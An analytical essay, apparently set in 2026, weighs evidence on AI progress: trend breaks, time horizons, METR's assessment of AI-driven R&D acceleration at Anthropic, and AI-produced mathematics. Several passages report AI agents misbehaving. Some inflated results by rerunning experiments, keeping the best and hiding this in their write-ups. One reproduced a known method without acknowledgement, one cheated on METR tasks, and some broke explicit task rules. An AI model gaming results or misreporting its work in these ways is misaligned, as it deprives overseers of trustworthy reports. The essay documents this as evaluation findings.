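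The study fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The third was a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five steepened continuously, ranging from a very gentle curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error on models released in the following six months. It then added one more model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out. It also checked whether dropping any single model would change which curve did best, and whether the results depended on how it chose the models. In one version, it filled in the days between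 record scores so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and the pair of separate lines did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data can't rule out a gradual acceleration with no boundary between phases. The pair of lines also had an advantage because it used each model's type, while the other curves used only the date. Testing on unseen data guards against overfitting, but not against choosing the boundary with hindsight.

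Epoch AI later updated the ECI result with data up to 1 September 2026. The top score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

This jump may explain the puzzling date in the first study. A single bent line can't include a jump, so if the scores jumped, the best-fitting bend comes too early, near the point where the two separate lines cross. Epoch AI's lines cross in about February 2024. A bend in April 2024 is therefore compatible with a change that began in September.

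WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because the benchmark restricts models unusually, giving them five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not aimed their recent RL at that kind of work. The index also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a real break.

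The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. These gains are real and valuable to customers, but they don't show that models improved faster at work that is hard to check. The one measure outside the main target of RL doesn't support that either. The acceleration is therefore good evidence that reasoning training works, but weaker evidence of a new phase for AI in general.

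### How fast time horizons double

In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated its trend with a larger set of tasks, and the recent growth looked faster.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7× |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The new tasks alone account for part of the change. METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which makes the measured growth between them faster. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. For models since 2023, the 95% interval for the new doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which overlaps the old interval.

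The scale could also produce a false break. Nguyen and Fithian found little difference in difficulty among tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes, so a small improvement can carry a model across that range. The best models crossed it during the period in which this test looks for a break. GPT-4 had a time horizon of under four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025.

Above 30 minutes the scale is much more regular, so later models give a cleaner check. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the time horizon grew from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling about every 113 days. That is slower than the 89-day figure but much faster than the old 196 days, so the scale can explain some of the speed-up but probably not all of it. ErnestScribbler points out another possible bias, which nobody outside METR can test. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled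 people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than reported.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The system card, which reports the model's abilities and risks, included a test for a second break, using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, calculated from public and internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the results. With a break placed at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

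The two ratios differ so much because there were hardly any models after the break. The second ratio depends almost entirely on the score and date of Mythos Preview, which came 61 days after Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the new slope would have been about half as steep. Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the trend would continue.

Todd offers four explanations for the jump:

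1. It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind on the index.
2. Anthropic increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which it can't keep repeating.
3. Models were acquiring general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting errors, which would make further gains on such tasks come faster.
4. AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd finds the first two explanations most plausible. The third is intuitively appealing because someone who can plan several weeks of work may seem able to plan several months. But a reader objected that junior programmers who can complete a feature alone in a few weeks can't necessarily direct a huge software project for years. Todd argues against the fourth that the help researchers got from earlier models was too small to have caused the jump.

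Comparing Anthropic's models with everyone else's strengthens the case that Anthropic was catching up. Outsiders converted the Mythos Preview score to Epoch AI's scale and got about 161. Todd was told that this is slightly too high because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's trend line for all companies stood at 159.5 that week, so the model was roughly on trend for the industry even though it was a large jump for Anthropic.

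Epoch AI's own scores show the same pattern. Anthropic's models improved by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 22.4 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5, the public model of the Mythos class. But Sonnet 4.5 was about 5 points below the industry's trend line and Fable 5 was half a point above it, so catching up with the trend accounts for all of Anthropic's acceleration on this index.

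This doesn't show why Anthropic could catch up, though Mythos Preview's larger training run is an obvious candidate. The choice of index also matters. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Anthropic could have moved ahead of the industry in programming and long tasks while only catching up in mathematics.

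METR's measurement, added in May, didn't settle the matter. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. If the horizon had kept doubling every 89 days after Opus 4.5, it would have reached about 15 hours when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the 16-hour figure fits the existing trend, with no second break. Earlier estimates, inferred from the jump in Anthropic's index, were 40 hours in Todd's article, which is within METR's interval, and 87 hours in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which is above it.

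### The models released since

Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was back on the company's old trend. It is a weak test of a change of pace, because it was a smaller model and came out too soon to have benefited from any help Mythos gave researchers. The later records and near-records on Epoch AI's scale are more informative.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Trend line on that date | Difference |
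|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.71 | 160.13 | +1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.48 | 161.95 | +0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.06 | 163.12 | −2.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.59 | 163.70 | −2.11 |

Each score has a 90% interval of roughly three points either way, so none of these differences means much alone. Epoch AI also included the first two models when it fitted the line, which makes them look closer to the trend. A line through only the eleven records up to March 2026 rises by 13.4 points a year. Progress was a little faster than that in the spring, when GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.3 points above the line and Fable 5 scored 1.4 above it. But no model had beaten Fable 5 by 1 September, and the record was then 1.7 points below the line.

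The twelve weeks without a record weren't a sign of a slowdown either. Two longer gaps had occurred since the first reasoning models, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after the data ended. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models had the top two scores by November. Epoch AI's line, extended to the middle of that month, reaches 168, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. A new record would have to be above that range to suggest a second break by itself. Hong's team also gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of them, including the top two, met the standard it expects of an employee. The ECI therefore still doesn't measure a good deal of what a job requires, even as scores rise.

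Time horizons became less useful over the same months. METR listed no figures for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 in its tracker, and Metavert reported that METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. In November, METR introduced new, longer tasks that restored some of the measure's range. Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially on those tasks. This fits a continuation of the faster trend and gives no clear sign of another break.

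The one important dissent is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it put progress since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This is close to the public scores for Anthropic's models, where the rate rose by a factor of 1.7 up to Fable 5. It doesn't match the best scores across all companies, which rose by 14.8 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by 18.2 points a year from then to Fable 5. That rate increase is a factor of about 1.2, and it disappears if the second period runs to 1 September. METR also saw internal Anthropic evidence, which the company would not let it publish, so the public scores can't refute its conclusion.

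### Was the RL speed-up temporary?

In February 2026, before Mythos Preview, some observers argued that the faster trend would soon end. Like Ord, they reasoned that companies could scale up RL cheaply only while it took a small share of training compute. After that, they expected growth in time horizons to slow during 2026 and return to a doubling every seven months in 2027.

On this view, the gains would last after the faster pace ended. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months gives almost seven doublings, compared with about three and a half at the old rate, so time horizons would end up roughly ten times longer than they would otherwise have been. A slowdown would therefore mean that RL had provided a large one-off gain, spread over two years, not that reasoning training had failed.

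The ECI shows no slowdown when this argument implies there should be one. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggests that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute at that company by July 2025. The ECI record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5 in June 2026. Time horizons also suggest no slowdown, but the evidence is weaker. If they had returned to doubling every 196 days after Opus 4.5, the best model would have had a horizon of about 8.6 hours when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. METR's central estimate for Mythos Preview is nearly twice that, but the lower end of its interval is 8.5 hours.

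Todd puts Opus 4.6 on the trend, or only slightly below it, even for horizons at an 80% success rate. These were the most promising evidence for a slowdown, because they had grown less than horizons at 50% in the latest models.

So the forecast was too early, at least for overall progress. Its reasoning about RL could still be right. Companies had begun to train much larger models by 2026, so growing gains from pretraining could have offset shrinking gains from RL. The forecast also allowed until 2027 for the full slowdown, so that part can't be tested yet.

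### Why a break doesn't identify its cause

A break in the trend shows when the pace changed, but its cause is hard to identify because many things changed at about the same time. Epoch AI notes that within a few months companies used more test-time compute, did more RL, and had models write out their reasoning, each of which could have raised the scores. Companies were also buying more training data in the subjects that benchmarks cover, which would raise the scores in much the same way.

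Comparing models released at about the same time helps a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out three days apart in February 2025. Claude, a reasoning model, scored 141.8 on the ECI, while GPT-4.5, a far more expensive non-reasoning model, scored 137.6. Claude's higher score clearly didn't come from more pretraining compute. But Claude also wrote longer answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training.

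If a company applies a new method once and then continues as before, its scores should jump and then rise at the old rate. The 4.7-point jump in the ECI looks like the result of such a change, which supports claim (2), that recent gains owe more to new methods than to more compute. The steeper slope afterwards requires a continuing cause, and the scores fit two possible causes equally well. Companies might have kept multiplying RL compute and adding practice tasks, which would count against claim (3), that the new methods are more than another quantity to scale. Or researchers might have kept making new discoveries, which would support claim (3).

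A constant pace can also hide large changes in inputs. The ECI rose at almost exactly the same rate before and after GPT-5, although OpenAI very likely used less training compute for that model than for GPT-4.5, and the largest training runs in history followed within a year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a related distinction between more research effort and easier research. Progress can speed up because companies put in more work, including work done by AI, or because each unit of work yields more, as it did when RL opened up a new source of gains. Someone who accepts that progress sped up but doubts that AI systems contributed much of the work has to attribute more of the speedup to research having become easier. Capability scores don't show which explanation is right, because they measure research output and not effort.

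## Whether AI systems are now producing the new methods

AI companies' own models may now be doing some of the research behind recent progress. In a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to measure how much, using internal records as well as capability scores. It found a large acceleration, which it attributed mostly to AI. AI systems have done much worse when asked to invent a training method in experiments.

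### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had a team at Anthropic equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. A passage of the assessment quoted by Mowshowitz also lists metrics on pretraining and RL, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speed-up, and its forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team neither requested nor had access to unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

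Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and the estimate varies a good deal depending on how the data are analyzed.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own earlier estimate | About 1.7× |
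| METR's main analysis, with newer internal models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× unsurprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these fit the data about equally well. An assumption of this kind is unavoidable because a capability index has no natural unit. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

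METR dated the internal models by the day most employees could use them. Including them makes a lasting change of pace more plausible, because the public scores alone could also reflect a single jump at Mythos Preview. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' models a poor comparison. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have inflated the ratio, and Anthropic's models were below the industry's trend line at the time.

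METR doesn't seem to have been seeking this result. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Training compute and the share due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's figures for compute in each domain of training, whereas outsiders have had to guess the amount from the company's supply of chips. Their guesses are consistent with METR's finding. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, they would have reached nearly 3 × 10^27 by April 2026, and the usual guess for Mythos Preview is only 10^27. The model could still have been an unusually large increase in compute for Anthropic, whose earlier runs may have been further below the industry's trend. But METR's finding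 is evidence against Todd's suggestion that an exceptional increase in compute explained the Mythos jump.

Compute still matters. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. But METR concludes that growth in training compute did not speed up enough to explain the faster progress, which supports claim (2), that recent gains owe more to new methods than to more compute. Suppose compute supplied 60% of Anthropic's progress before October 2025. If it kept contributing the same absolute amount while total progress doubled, its share fell to 30%. Even if compute had supplied all the earlier progress, its share would now be only half.

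With the 1.4-fold estimate, the 60% falls to 43%, which still favours claim (2), but with the lowest estimate, 1.1, it falls only to 55%. The calculation also assumes that a given increase in compute produces as much progress as before, which scale-dependent methods could make false. The remaining share includes better data, more practice tasks and longer answers as well as new methods. METR's result is therefore good evidence that most of the progress at one company, on tasks with checkable answers, now comes from something other than extra training compute, but weaker evidence that it comes from ideas.

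METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in the rate of progress, not of all progress. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1, or 40% of current progress. Without AI the rate would have been 1.2, so AI made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

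That is close to what Anthropic had reported about itself. According to Benzinga (2026), the company's August Risk Report put the effect of AI on its research below a factor of two, but with less confidence than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

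The acceleration probably didn't begin with AI. METR thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. This agrees with Anthropic's statement in April that human research explained the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview. By October 2026 METR thought AI was the main factor, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

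Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and, according to METR, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress among the missing material. The estimates of algorithmic progress matter most for assessing claim (2). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Others have used this conclusion in forecasts of general AI, but the analysis behind it was redacted. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

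Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. It would have little reason to worry about that if its only advantage were having more chips, so its concern is slight evidence that methods matter.

### Asking AI to invent a training method

Claim (3), that the new methods are more than another quantity to scale, depends partly on who invents them, while claim (2) does not. If AI systems could invent methods reliably, a company could get more methods by running more copies of those systems, and methods would become another quantity that scales with compute.

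*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this ability that Epoch AI ran in October 2026, in which an agent had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong baseline. The standard of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access, and had to come up with the ideas, write the code and interpret the results.

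By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. But the method slowed training, and Epoch AI reduced the figure to 15% after comparing scores at similar running times and excluding gains from breaking the task's rules. Even that improvement seems to have come from techniques Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. Training involves chance, so this can make a useless method look good. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs can be expected to score about 1.5 points above the method's average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and barely mentioned them in its write-up, while Sol left its repeats out of its write-up entirely.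 Someone therefore had to check every result by hand, which reduces the benefit of delegating the research.

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several negative experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still didn't match the original. These results complicate the idea that AI systems are excellent engineers who only lack ideas, because the models also had difficulty turning a known idea into a working method.

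The test covers only one invention, though, which Epoch AI chose because it had succeeded. Most human ideas fail, and the failures rarely become papers. A competent researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might well have produced nothing either. A human control group would show how far the agents fall short of people. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

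Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used what they call shadow evaluations. An agent gets the central question of a good unpublished paper, so it can't have memorised the answer, and the paper's authors grade its output. The team used two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The same kinds of failure appeared when the team repeated the experiment with a different model and different agent software.

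Some of the failures had little to do with originality. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by the same researchers, the agents broke explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get reviews from an AI tool and how long the paper could be. Better training could plausibly fix this sooner than it fixes poor judgement. Two papers are also a very small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own.

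Ordinary peer review has produced the most favourable result for AI, but it is less informative than grading by people who know the question well. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

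Prime Intellect, an AI company, also tested the research ability of AI models without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

Human contestants often win in the same way. Inventions account for only about 14% of the speed-up in the NanoGPT contest, on a logarithmic scale, so a system that can't invent anything might still contribute much of the measured progress.

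### How both findings can be true

Suppose AI can speed up some of the work in a research project and can't help with the rest. If the first kind takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. The unassisted work soon dominates.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 12 times faster | Instantaneous |
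|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 50% | 1.5× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 2.1× | 3.8× | 5× |

The column for 12 times comes from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, in which staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Even if the number were accurate, the company as a whole could have sped up much less. If 44% of the work became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, the total speed-up would be 1.7 times, the figure that METR's estimates imply for AI. The rest could include waiting for training runs to finish, which faster programming doesn't shorten, and deciding what to try next.

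The same formula applies to invention. If finding and judging ideas takes 10% of a project's time and AI can't help with it, AI could still make the project up to ten times faster by doing everything else. A twofold acceleration therefore doesn't require any good ideas from AI, and agents that fail Epoch AI's test could still have produced it. METR's description of the work supports this. METR says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life".

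The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, which they don't. One of them told METR that staff used to leave some ideas untested because each would have taken a day or two to program, and that with AI help they now try far more. Suppose one idea in fifty works. A team that tests five a week finds a new method every ten weeks, and one that tests twenty-five finds one every two weeks, even if every idea still comes from a person. Faster engineering can therefore produce more new methods even if neither people nor AI systems get better at inventing them.

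The gain is probably smaller in practice. Researchers tend to try their most promising ideas first, so additional ideas succeed less often, and every experiment needs chips. The most important methods may not stand out in small experiments. The transformer's advantage, for example, grew with scale.

By most accounts, people still choose the direction of AI research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published at the end of November 2026, describes AI agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. In some projects the agents also propose and test ideas, but people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic went further in June, according to The Decoder, saying that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction and that Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts. The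 two descriptions may be compatible, because a few decisions can determine most of what a laboratory does.

If Anthropic's description is right, AI currently speeds up the search for improvements within a known approach. This can support claim (2) as long as such improvements last. It is little evidence for or against claim (4), that general AI needs ideas not yet found, because such an idea would be one of the paradigm shifts that Anthropic left out.

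### Code output and staff surveys

Companies also publish figures on how much their employees produce with AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much finished code into the company's shared programs per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic dates the first rise to 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and a steeper one to 2026, when models could work unattended for longer. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code.

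Anthropic says the eightfold figure for code output almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. AI can produce long programs for small purposes, and engineers may now write software that wasn't worth the effort before. If research progress had kept pace with code output, Anthropic's models would have been improving around eight times as fast as before, but METR estimated that they were improving about twice as fast.

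In a test closer to research, Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a real improvement in a useful skill, but a program can run faster without using a new method. The task also has a clear target and an automatic score, which is the kind of work RL trains models to do. On Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

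OpenAI's main published statistic is token output per researcher, which The Decoder reports more than doubled with GPT-5.6. This shows that researchers used the model much more, but a researcher can double the tokens by running several agents on the same problem and discarding most of the results. The same article describes a more impressive case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol independently post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague request. This is substantial AI development work, but it doesn't necessarily require a new method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that no model in the family reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

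Surveys of staff have similar problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines Anthropic's report of a fourfold gain in productivity. On a straightforward interpretation, the company gets as much done as it would if its technical staff had no AI but did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay calls so large an effect very unlikely. Employees may instead have been thinking of the tasks they give to Claude, many of which they would otherwise have done more simply or not at all.

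In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic had cited as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Surveys with these faults could be wrong in either direction, so they are no more reliable as evidence for a large speed-up than as evidence against one.

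One way to measure how much AI speeds up developers is to time them on similar tasks with and without it. METR has tried this, but by early 2026 the experiment had problems (METR, 2026). More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and losing them probably made the measured speed-up too small. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who volunteered, and the timings became unreliable for people who ran several agents at once. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

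## Forecasts of general AI that rest on the phases

In February 2025, Wyeth argued that general AI was probably decades away. He said a crux of his view was that language models had never done anything important, such as proving a theorem that people cared about. A reader asked in the comments what he would think if a model became the main contributor to a paper in physics or pure mathematics by the following winter. Wyeth replied that "this would completely change my mind" if the result was true and at least somewhat interesting.

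### The proofs of 2026

Models passed that test in 2026 by a wide margin. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the conjecture arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics and credits the proof to Alpöge working with Anthropic's internal Claude models.

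The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but people still have to check that it proves the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers did this within a day. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the proof, two independent tools confirmed that its conclusion exactly matches Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the reasoning.

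OpenAI had released a much larger batch of results six weeks earlier. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave to one model. Of the 372, 63% are full solutions and another 27% are proofs of special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They estimate that each of the 372 results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, including failures.

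In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of these results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some practical. That is enough by Wyeth's standard, since he asked for theorems people care about, not products.

The reasoning behind his forecast also did badly. Reasoning models already existed in February 2025, and Wyeth said in the comments that he did not expect long chains of reasoning to work as a method of deliberation. He thought RL would succeed at programming help but not at making discoveries. The companies have published little about how they trained these models, so they may have found important new methods since then. If so, the search took under two years, while Wyeth had expected decades.

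Besides theorems, his list of failures included writing that anyone would want to read in ten years and new insights in science, where the 2026 record is much thinner. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes Toby Ord's view that AI systems are starting to automate proof but have given very little sign that they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million reward, without that ability. Both points are fair. The proofs show that models can do first-rate research when the question is fixed and a computer can check the answer, as it can with a formal proof, but they are little evidence of how well models would do at work that consists mostly of choosing the question.

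### Other dated forecasts

The reports of a slowdown in late 2024 are harder to score because they combined two forecasts. The first, that larger pretraining runs would disappoint, held for about a year, through GPT-4.5, but failed in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra brought large gains. The second, which many readers took from the headlines, was that AI as a whole would stop improving much. It was wrong almost at once, since reasoning models improved more than twice as fast on the ECI as the models before them. *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever*, a reply written when OpenAI's o3 was new, argued that progress had become harder to see because few users ask graduate-level science questions, and this argument has held up. In about a year, models had gone from barely beating random guesses on such questions to outscoring experts.

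In a comment on Wyeth's post, Julian Bradshaw noted that the waits between whole-numbered GPTs had roughly doubled each time, from 248 days to 469 to 1,020, which would put GPT-5 in 2028. OpenAI had just promised it within months, so Bradshaw thought progress was ahead of the old pattern. Thane Ruthenis disagreed, replying that the numbering implied a model a hundred times larger than GPT-4 and that the promised product would not be that model. Ruthenis guessed that a model that large would appear in 2026, once the data centres existed. Ruthenis was right about GPT-5, which very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The guess about 2026 was also close, as rough estimates put GPT-6 Astra at 50 to 100 times GPT-4's training compute.

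Some people who expected fast progress have had to revise their forecasts to be even faster. Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* mentions that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)" in March 2026, about predictions she had made in January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, had a bigger surprise. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. The group derives the 1.7 figure from METR's report on Anthropic.

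A miss like that may not discredit the model as it normally would, because METR also said it would not be surprised if the total speed-up were only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, its own effect would be a factor of about 1.2, and the August forecast would look much better.

More of these forecasts underestimated the pace of progress than overestimated it, but the record is not a reliable guide. Forecasters tend to write about their surprises, and the dates for the boldest predictions, of general AI in 2027 or by 2030, have not yet arrived.

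### Extending the trend

The simplest forecasts ignore the phases and extend the trend in past capability scores, regardless of what produced the gains. Scott Alexander defends this approach in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He argues that in the past, a new method usually let scaling continue after scaling the old one had stopped producing results efficiently. He therefore expects that if language models stall, companies will try ideas they already have, and after a few months of confusion, progress will resume from where it stopped.

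OpenAI's reasoning models arrived just as the company was finding larger pretraining runs disappointing, but new methods don't always come so quickly. Forty-odd years passed between multi-layer networks and modern deep learning, although researchers in those decades also lacked powerful enough computers.

Extrapolating a trend line still requires choosing the date from which to fit it. METR put the time horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in April 2026, and a working month of 167 hours is about 3.4 doublings away. Models would reach it in early 2028 at the rate since 2019, one doubling every 196 days, or in February 2027 at the rate since 2024, one every 89 days. Using the faster rate assumes that whatever changed in 2024 is permanent, so the forecast still depends on an assumption about phases.

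Neither line shows when general AI will arrive. A system with a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate would complete half of the month-long tasks that a program can score, which falls short of doing nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

### Multiplying the inputs

Forecasters usually work with effective compute, whose yearly growth is the product of growth in hardware and growth in software. To work out what happens if hardware growth slows, they have to separate the two. The figures below are only an illustration.

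| Case | Training compute, per year | Software, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
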